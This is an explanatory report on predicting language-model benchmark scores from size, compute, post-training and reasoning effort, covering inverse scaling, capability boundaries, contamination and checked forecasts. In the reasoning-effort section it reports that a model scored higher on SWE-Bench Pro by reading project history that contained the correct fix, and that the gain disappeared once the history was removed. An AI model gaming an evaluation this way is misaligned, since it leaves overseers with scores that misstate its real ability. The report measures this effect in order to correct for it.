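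A shift of this size does little harm if the same software tested every model and affected all their scores similarly, because the fitted curve then includes it. The risk is greater when the scores come from different sources. If one program tested a family's small model and another will test the large one, the family intercept will include the first program's effect, and the forecast could be several points off even if the predictor is otherwise perfect. Rerunning the small model with the settings planned for the large one would avoid most of this error and take little compute.

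## Why do some tasks defy prediction from size?

Even with the same scoring rule and testing software, the relationship between model size and score varies by task. Scores on some tasks closely follow an S-curve as models grow, while scores on others stay flat over a wide range of sizes, stop rising early or fall. A predictor fitted to small models can therefore get even the direction of change wrong.

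### Five shapes

Most prediction methods rely on scores rising steadily with model size. Scores on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test, rose steadily in the models that Krajewski and colleagues trained. Forecasts from the smaller runs missed the larger runs' scores by an average of 3.0 points on HellaSwag and 1.9 on ARC-Easy.

On other tasks, scores stay flat for a long stretch before they rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found this pattern on MMLU and GSM8K in the OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The smallest model stayed at or near chance throughout training, while the two larger ones rose above chance before training ended. The point where the rise begins also depends on the training recipe. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is well past that point, but GPT-3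 models of similar size were not.

Scores can also plateau. HellaSwag scores stopped improving among the larger Yi-1.5 models, so results on the same benchmark can rise steadily in one set of models and level off in another.

Some benchmark scores fall as models get larger. For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. One winning task, Resisting Correction, requires the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Larger models more often corrected a misspelled word instead of copying it, perhaps because they had learned more firmly what normal sentences look like. McKenzie and colleagues trace other declines to faulty reasoning in the training text, misleading worked examples, and easier tasks that resemble the real one.

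Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, another winner, falls and then rises with scale. The model must judge from a bet's expected value whether it was worth taking. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Models start near chance and drop below it at about 10²² FLOP, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, including Hindsight Neglect. Scores kept falling on four tasks and rose on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier, misleading task, such as judging a bet by its outcome,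 and that larger models learn to ignore it. They did not test this explanation.

Later models no longer fail on several of these tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, a logic task, and most were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect. The experiment varied the length of reasoning rather than model size, so it doesn't show how scores change with size. But forecasts that extended the contest's downward trends to these models would have been far too low.

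On some tasks, accuracy still falls with size in current models that take images as well as text. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models from four families and compared every pair of sizes within a family on each category of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model gave at least five more correct answers. On a jigsaw task, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 84% and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 62%. The smaller of two Molmo 2 models also scored 21 points higher than the larger one on that task.

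Many of the weaker cases may be due to luck. Only 133 of the 375 cases passed a significance test at the 5% level, and with more than 10,000 comparisons, luck could produce about that many. The largest gaps are much too big to be luck, and 13 categories showed a fall in at least three of the four families. In 87% of the affected combinations of family and category, scores moved both up and down as size increased, rather than falling steadily. Besides size, models within a family can also differ in their image encoders or training data.

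A mismatch between the training text and the task can also make scores fall. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of languages and then fine-tuned it to translate. When the pretraining text was half English and half French, English-to-French translation scores rose steadily as pretraining continued. When it was all English, the scores sometimes fluctuated or fell, even though the loss on the translations kept improving. The experiment varied the amount of text, not model size, but the same problem could affect a family whose larger models train on more text.

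The prompt can also affect how scores change with model size. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark questions on which small models beat large ones. Asking for short answers cut the gap on these questions from 44 points to 15, mostly by raising the large models' scores. Some of that gain would probably appear with any new prompt, because Hakim selected questions that the large models answered badly.

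### How many tasks rise predictably?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tried to measure how common irregular shapes are. They reanalysed results on 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), a study that trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections.

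A task counted as predictable if its scores closely followed a simple function of the loss:

score ≈ a × e^(cL) + b

L is the loss on a fixed set of text, and a, b and c are fitted separately for each task. The scores for such a task fall on a straight line when plotted against e^(cL). The paper gives no numerical cutoff for how close the fit had to be.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

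Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which also includes code. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to score much higher for a given loss when they measured it on programming languages. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which training data looked better. The models' scores were identical in both comparisons. RedPajama models probably have a lower loss on code without being any better at these tasks.

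The researchers could compare Gadre and colleagues' results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first set of results but rose cleanly in the second. The two teams had used different model designs, prompts, testing software and numbers of answer options. MMLU scores rose in both sets, but with very different amounts of noise. BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, showed a trend only in the first set, because the models in the second covered too narrow a range of losses.

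### Does the 39% apply to public model families?

The 39% figure comes from small models, the largest of which took only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so it is not an estimate of how many benchmarks are predictable from size in general. For their own forecasts, Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of the 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. Many of the other tasks may look irregular simply because most of the models scored close to chance.

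The standard also excludes tasks that a size-based predictor could handle. Lourie and colleagues put a task in the "breakthrough" group when an S-curve described it better than their formula, but most size-based predictors use an S-curve. The reversals caused by changing the validation text don't affect a predictor based on parameters, training tokens and family, because it doesn't use loss.

Results from public families are more encouraging. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), an early account of Owen's predictor, covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures across five powers of ten in compute. Its forecasts of overall scores on MMLU and BIG-bench, up to one power of ten ahead, had a mean absolute error of 6 points. On single BIG-bench tasks, more than half of the forecasts had errors below 10%, but some were far worse. Differences between families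 add scatter, but a wide range of compute makes the trend easier to see. Some tasks that looked unpredictable in earlier studies with few models showed a trend when more models were included.

The sensitivity to test settings does carry over to public families, whose published scores often come from different testing software.

### Why is a flat stretch so hard to see past?

Scores from models that perform at chance are almost no help in predicting where scores will begin to rise. Suppose two four-option benchmarks follow S-curves with the same slope, steeper than in the earlier examples, but one reaches its midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP and the other at 10²⁶.

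| Training compute (FLOP) | Early-rising benchmark | Late-rising benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10²¹ | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10²² | 0.252 | 0.250 |
| 10²³ | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.625 | 0.252 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.964 | 0.286 |

*Invented scores. Both curves have a slope of 3 per tenfold increase in compute.*

If a developer's largest model used 10²² FLOP, its scores on the benchmarks would differ by only 0.002. Chance alone moves a score on 1,000 questions by about 0.014, so the developer would need roughly 220,000 questions to tell the curves apart. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the scores differ by 0.68.

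The size at which a score begins to rise may differ between training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each started from different random values. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all ten models succeeded at 160 and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that succeeded learned the task at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

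The ability appeared when the model learned which parts of the earlier text to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into a checkpoint from just before then gave that checkpoint most of the ability. Chance partly determines whether a small model learns such a pattern in time.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar split on MMLU. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5 models to random values 80 times and trained each copy further, with MMLU questions making up a tenth of the data. Some of the 0.5-billion-parameter copies scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while the rest scored at least 25%. All the 1.5-billion-parameter copies scored around chance or better. A public family normally has only one training run per size, so nobody can tell whether a low score was typical or unlucky.

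### Finding the rise by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the task itself and found that the rise then begins in weaker models. Using more examples moves it to even weaker models. They use this shift to try to work out where the rise would begin without fine-tuning.

They start with checkpoints from one training run, all scoring near chance. They fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, F, and fit this formula to the scores:

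score = A × max(E(F) − L, 0) + B

E(F) = k × (log F)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as the model improves. The score stays at the floor B until L drops below E(F), then rises linearly with slope A as L falls further. The fit also sets k, α and C, which describe how E(F) changes with F. Setting F to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted loss at which the score starts to rise without fine-tuning.

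The researchers tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against the two larger models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true starting loss, which was the researchers' standard for success.

Removing the later checkpoints from the fit tested how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, it could predict a rise that needed 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from even weaker checkpoints missed the target. On GSM8K, one forecast within the limit also failed, although forecasts from both weaker and stronger checkpoints succeeded.

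The 0.1 tolerance is fairly generous, since Snell and colleagues equate a drop in loss of about 0.15 with growing a LLaMA 2 model from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. The method also predicts only where scores begin to rise, not how high they will go, so it can't replace a score forecast.

The 325-billion figure comes from a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of problems. The estimated range for where scores would start to rise was 250 to 500 billion parameters. Nobody has been able to check this, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large. Llama 3.1 405B is in that range, but Meta trained it on different text, and much more of it.

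*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts abilities from an early sign inside the model instead of from fine-tuning. Before a model can continue repeated sequences, it develops a component that looks back at the previous token. Across 30 small models with the same design, when this component formed had a rank correlation of 0.98 with when the ability appeared. The warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. The method works only for abilities with a known early sign, and it predicts when an ability will appear within a run, not which size of model will have it.

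### Why are averages easier to predict?

Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of luck. On a task with 100 four-option questions, luck moves a chance-level score by about 4.3 points. The average over 20 such tasks moves by only about 1 point.

Averaging over tasks also smooths out jumps. Suppose ten tasks each jump from 0 to 100% at different amounts of compute, spaced half a power of ten apart. A forecast that puts one jump slightly too late can be off by 100 points on that task but by only 10 points on the average. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports the same effect in learning over time, where the curves for single tasks were jagged but the average over many tasks was close to a smooth S-curve. The paper's mathematical explanation requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and learning speeds.

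Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks they chose to within 1 percentage point, for a model that took 20 times as much compute as all the models used in the fit combined. They warn that single tasks can be hard to predict. Predicting an average is a safe choice for ranking models overall, but it doesn't help someone who needs one particular ability. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, overall scores mostly rose with size even in families where some categories fell by more than 20 points. Averaging also can't remove an error that affects every task in the same direction, such as a wrong estimate of a family's efficiency.

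Some individual tasks are predictable too. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used small models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 tasks. Forecasts for MMLU, TriviaQA, Social IQa and the programming test MBPP+ were off by 2–3% of the actual score. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where the target model's score fluctuated more near the end of training (correlation 0.65). Averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints reduced this noise and improved the forecasts.

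### Predicting a benchmark with no history

A new benchmark has no past scores from which to fit a curve or infer which skills it tests. Its format gives the chance level, and the larger of two models in a family is usually the safer guess for the higher score, but neither fact is enough to predict the score itself. In Saxena and colleagues' comparisons, the smaller model was clearly ahead only 3.6% of the time.

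Using the curve from a similar benchmark is risky, as the two sets of CommonsenseQA results show. Developers also tend to make new benchmarks harder than old ones, so scores will probably start to rise at a larger model size. A language model's estimate from a written description of the test is only a rough guide.

It is usually better to run the benchmark on a few existing models, starting with a weak one and a strong one. If the strong one scores well above chance, Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough to fit a useful curve. If even the strongest available model scores at chance, the results show only that scores begin to rise at some point beyond that model. Fine-tuning might then locate that point, but in Snell and colleagues' tests it worked only up to about four times the compute of the best model used in the fit.

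## Does size still predict scores after post-training and long reasoning?

Most of the predictions so far were for base models, or for families whose members had similar post-training. Most people use models with heavier post-training, and many developers may post-train the same base model. Llama 3 8B is the base model for 633 of the post-trained models that Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Prescriptive Scaling*. All 633 have the same parameter count, pretraining text and pretraining compute, so a predictor using only those facts must give them all the same score.

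Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate what they call the *capability boundary* instead of the average score. For each benchmark, this is the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given pretraining compute.

### From an average to a boundary

The data include about 5,000 models from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 other open-weight models themselves, with releases running up to March 2026. Each record pairs a post-trained model's score with the pretraining compute of its base model. The main analysis covers the six benchmarks of the second leaderboard and uses a familiar curve:

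boundary = y₀ + L × S(a + b log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the floor and L is the height of the rise above it. The slope b can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute grows.

Quantile regression makes this curve a boundary by penalising errors unequally. Each point a model scores above the curve adds 0.98 to the penalty, and each point below adds 0.02. Suppose 100 models have the same compute. Raising the curve slightly reduces the penalty by 0.98 per point for each model above it and increases it by 0.02 per point for each model below it. These changes cancel when two models are above the curve and 98 are below, because 2 × 0.98 = 98 × 0.02.

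A boundary can be steadier than an average because it depends less on which models people publish. If 100 models average 40% and hobbyists then add 50 that score 10%, the average drops to 30%, but the boundary moves only from about the second-best score to about the third-best.

The single best score would be a poor substitute because it tends to rise as people try more models, even if their methods don't improve, and because one odd model can determine it. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The next-best scores among models with the same base were 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but leaked questions or overfitting to the benchmarks could produce such scores.

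### Does the boundary hold for later models?

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and measured what share of the next period's models scored below it. The target was 98%, and the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
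|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.83 | Large | Some early drift |
| BBH | 0.70 | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.56 | Small | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.54 | Large | Rising |
| MuSR | 0.54 | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | 0.42 | Small | Stable |

The boundary shifted over time on the two benchmarks where post-training raises scores most. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary, so better post-training can't move it as much.

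The 2-point figure is a weak test of the boundary's accuracy. The target is for 98% of models to score below the boundary, so a boundary set far too high, even at a perfect score, would miss the target by only 2 points. The fitting penalty is a better test of how much compute helps, because it also grows when the boundary is too high. On the next period's models, the S-curve's average penalty was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute.

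These tests also looked only one period ahead and stayed within the compute range of the fitting data, so they tested forecasts over time, not over size. Many of the later models came from base models already in the data. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves include newer families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Nearly all of these models' scores stayed below the old boundaries, with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5.

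The boundary can move, so analysts need to refit it. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same boundary using a well-chosen sample of models that cost about a fifth as much to test as the full set.

### The same size at different dates

A second fit uses parameter count and release date instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it estimates that the attainable score rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data.

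These values come from a fitted curve, not from actual 13-billion-parameter models, and such fits are usually least certain at the ends of the date range. The benchmarks still differ greatly. Assuming the formula uses natural logarithms, doubling the parameter count at the latest date would raise the attainable score by about 8 points on MMLU-Pro but only 2 on MATH Level 5, where there is little room for improvement. Size still matters on MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that storing facts takes parameters.

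Part of the rise in mathematics probably comes from longer pretraining. Training 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than older models of that size used. But compute can't explain the whole rise, because the boundary in the table is only about 0.54 at that level. That boundary pools models from several periods, while the 0.94 is for the latest date, so an attainable score is hard to interpret without a date.

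Closed models show a similar contrast. In Epoch AI's data on models with known or estimated training compute, Zhang and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not.

### What a boundary can't tell about one model

Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as a level that a reasonably competitive developer can reliably reach. But by definition, a model picked at random from the data has a 2% chance of exceeding it. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same population, a developer would need about 35 attempts for an even chance of exceeding the boundary. A skilled team should have better odds, but we can't use the curve to estimate how much better.

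The boundary also doesn't show how far below it a particular model will score. Two benchmarks could have the same boundary of 0.54, with typical scores of 0.50 on one and 0.20 on the other. To predict one model's score, an analyst still needs results from related models with similar post-training, which a family intercept uses.

### Practice on the test's kind of task

Training a model on questions similar to a benchmark's can raise its score, even if it never sees the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Such training makes models from different years hard to compare.

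Among 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap between generations shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models improved far more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on a lot of similar data.

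Results on ARC and HellaSwag support this explanation. Newer models had little or no advantage when the software compared the probabilities of the full answers. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorisation of the questions can't easily explain a lead that appears in only one format. Fine-tuning all the models on the multiple-choice questions reduced these gaps to about 1 point.

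The preparation also made scores easier to predict from compute. Among the older models, a linear fit of MMLU scores to log compute had an R² of 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.95 after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. The compute at which scores began to rise fell from about 10²² FLOP to about 6 × 10²⁰. Differences between families also shrank. Before the preparation, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Afterward, all three families followed similar curves. On tests like these, a family intercept may mostly measure how much the family's models have been trained on similar tasks.

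The newer models may have been better at more than the format, even if scores were equal after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 600,000 problems also teaches mathematics, and that much training could hide a real difference in what the models knew beforehand. This explanation is less convincing for MMLU, where the fine-tuning questions came from other tests and wouldn't have taught much of the knowledge MMLU requires.

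### Reasoning training and distillation

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) applied the same idea to models trained to reason. They compared the Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions that Qwen and other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model.

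Wang and Heckel prepared every model with two rounds of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The first round used a single problem with a known answer. The second used the benchmark's own questions without their answers, and rewarded a model for matching its most common answer across several attempts. Afterward, the 27-point gap almost disappeared.

Training on the test questions could have inflated the scores, so Wang and Heckel repeated the procedure using only half of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Scores on the unused half were almost the same as on the half used for training.

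The paper concludes that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. However, its preparation step is itself a form of reasoning training. The experiment shows that this base model can gain most of the 27 points with little extra training, but the difference remains for anyone using the models as published, and a predictor that ignores post-training would miss it.

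One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage after the preparation. DeepSeek made these models by *distillation*, training smaller models on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the test provides. It also complicates size-based prediction, because a smaller model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, which isn't included in the smaller model's own N, D or C.

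### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The survey *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) distinguishes this from training on other examples of the same task. It cites studies in which OpenAI's models did better on benchmarks released before the models than on later ones, after allowing for difficulty. Either leaked questions or training on similar examples could cause this pattern.

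Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination on AIME 2025 by comparing 90 models' scores on that exam with their scores on MATH500. If the AIME questions had leaked, models released after the exam in February 2025 should have scored higher on it than their MATH500 results would suggest. They scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This doesn't rule out a small effect, or leaks of MATH500, which was public before any of the models came out.

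The source of the extra points matters for a forecast because it determines whether they will carry over to another test. Practice with multiple-choice questions should help on any benchmark in that format, while memorised answers help only on the benchmark that leaked.

### One model, several scores

Many current models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much intermediate text they generate before answering. In multi-step tasks, it can also change how often they use tools and check their work. The setting doesn't change the model's parameters, so a predictor based on size gives the same estimate at every effort level, even though the model's scores differ.

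*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different settings, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 called Luna, Terra and Sol. Of the three, Luna was the cheapest to run and Sol the most expensive, which suggests that Sol is the largest, although price isn't enough to determine a parameter count.

| Benchmark | Version | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
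|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026 | Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |

*Scores in per cent. Terminal-Bench tests multi-step work on a computer's command line.*

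The effort setting can affect scores more than the choice of version. On GPQA Diamond, it changes Luna's score by 26 points. The gap between Luna and Sol on that benchmark is 18 points with reasoning off and 3 points at extra-high effort. On AIME, Luna at extra-high effort matches Sol at low effort.

Much of that range comes from turning reasoning off. With reasoning on, Luna's GPQA score varies by 8 points, about the same as the 9-point gap between Luna and Sol at low effort.

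The gaps at high effort are small partly because no model can score much above 99.7% on AIME. Terminal-Bench scores are further from the maximum, and Sol still leads Luna there by 11 points at extra-high effort. But each model attempted the 89 tasks only once per setting, so the scores are uncertain by about 9 points in either direction.

More reasoning effort also narrowed the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 Nano on a simpler language task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify the meaning of a word in context. More effort raised GPT-5.5's score from 95.0% to 95.6% and GPT-5 Nano's from 77.0% to 84.3%.

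On other benchmarks, more effort widened the gap or made no clear difference. *CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about physical systems from images and gives credit only if all six steps are correct. Going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis, GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, but Qwen 3.8 Max did worse at high effort (24.4) than at medium (26.3). Qwen's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, is shorter than those of the other models, and longer reasoning fills it sooner.

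In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the Astra model ran about five times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort but did not detectably improve across 100 tasks.

Random variation between runs can also hide the effect of a model's effort setting. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on a particle-physics analysis three times at each of four effort settings. Low effort was clearly worse, but the three runs at the default setting ranged from 8% to 89% of an expert's score. A formula based on size could not accurately predict the score of a single run on such a task.

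### Can a predictor include effort?

The simplest solution is to treat each combination of model and effort setting as a separate entry, much as *Sloth* separates base models from instruction-tuned ones. A family intercept estimated from a small model at high effort could then help predict the score of a larger model in the same family at high effort, but it would poorly predict the larger model's score with reasoning off.

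A reasoning setting such as "high" can mean quite different amounts of computation in different models. Sun and colleagues describe how Qwen3 cuts off its reasoning when it reaches a token budget, while Kimi K3's developer penalised overlong reasoning during training. The number of reasoning tokens would be a better input to the prediction, but nobody knows it exactly until the model has run.

The relationship between tokens and scores also changes over time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks, and on four of them they used fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. A predictor fitted to older models would therefore tend to underestimate the score of a newer model that used the same number of tokens.

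Some apparent gains from effort come from finding the answer instead of working it out. In SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, the project history supplied with each task can contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. They then removed the history and restricted internet access:

| Version of the test | Luna, low | Luna, extra high | Sol, low | Sol, extra high |
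|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.6 | 84.1 | 61.4 | 77.3 |
| Corrected | 47.7 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 59.1 |

*Scores in per cent on 44 tasks, with one attempt at each.*

On the corrected test, Luna's gain from extra effort shrank from 45 points to 9, and Sol's disappeared. The sample is small, but all eight models scored lower on the corrected test than on the original at their highest effort setting. A predictor fitted to the original scores would have reflected how much effort helps a model find the leaked fix.

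### When developers keep the size secret

Outsiders often can't predict a frontier model's score from its size because the parameter count, training compute and dataset size are unavailable, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 2026 table of scores, only 25 of 84 models had published sizes. Some developers of closed models publish the sizes of their open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma models. But a family intercept fitted to those may not apply to the closed models, which may be trained differently.

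Li's test of obscure facts can estimate a hidden parameter count, but only to within a factor of about three. On the invented four-option curve, that uncertainty turns a prediction of 0.63 into a range from 0.52 to 0.73, even if the analyst knows the amount of training text. The analyst would also have to run the model to make the estimate, and its scores on other benchmarks would then probably be a better guide than its inferred size.

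Someone inside the company still knows N and D, so they can use all the methods described so far. Outsiders have to rely on public information, such as release dates and the scores of earlier models. They can use it to forecast how good the best model will be by a certain date, but not how a model of a given size will perform.

### A forecast checked against the outcome

Pimpale and colleagues made such a forecast in February 2025. They predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems, in two steps:

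Elo = c × release date + d

score = S(e × Elo + f)

Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers fitted the first equation only to models that had the highest rating when they were released, and the second to all models with results.

The first test of the method used 38 older models and the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. For the best models of each period, the RMSE was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from release date and 11.9 when predicting directly from training compute. Few models were the best of their period, so these differences are uncertain.

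The forecast also depended on the software around the model, which supplies its tools and instructions. With a simple setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public setup using the same model solved 62.2%. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with a simple setup and 87% with the best available one. (A summary earlier in the paper gives 55% and 85%.)

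Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was about 6 points too high. The lower forecast was about 20 points too low. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, the same model solved about 74% of the problems with a minimal setup that could only run shell commands. Pimpale and colleagues used a different setup, but a difference in simple tools is unlikely to explain such a large error.

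Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored recent progress in reasoning. That could explain the error in the lower forecast but not in the higher one, which was too high. The two forecasts implied that a better setup would still add 33 points in early 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was about 7 points, and some of that may have come from different effort settings.
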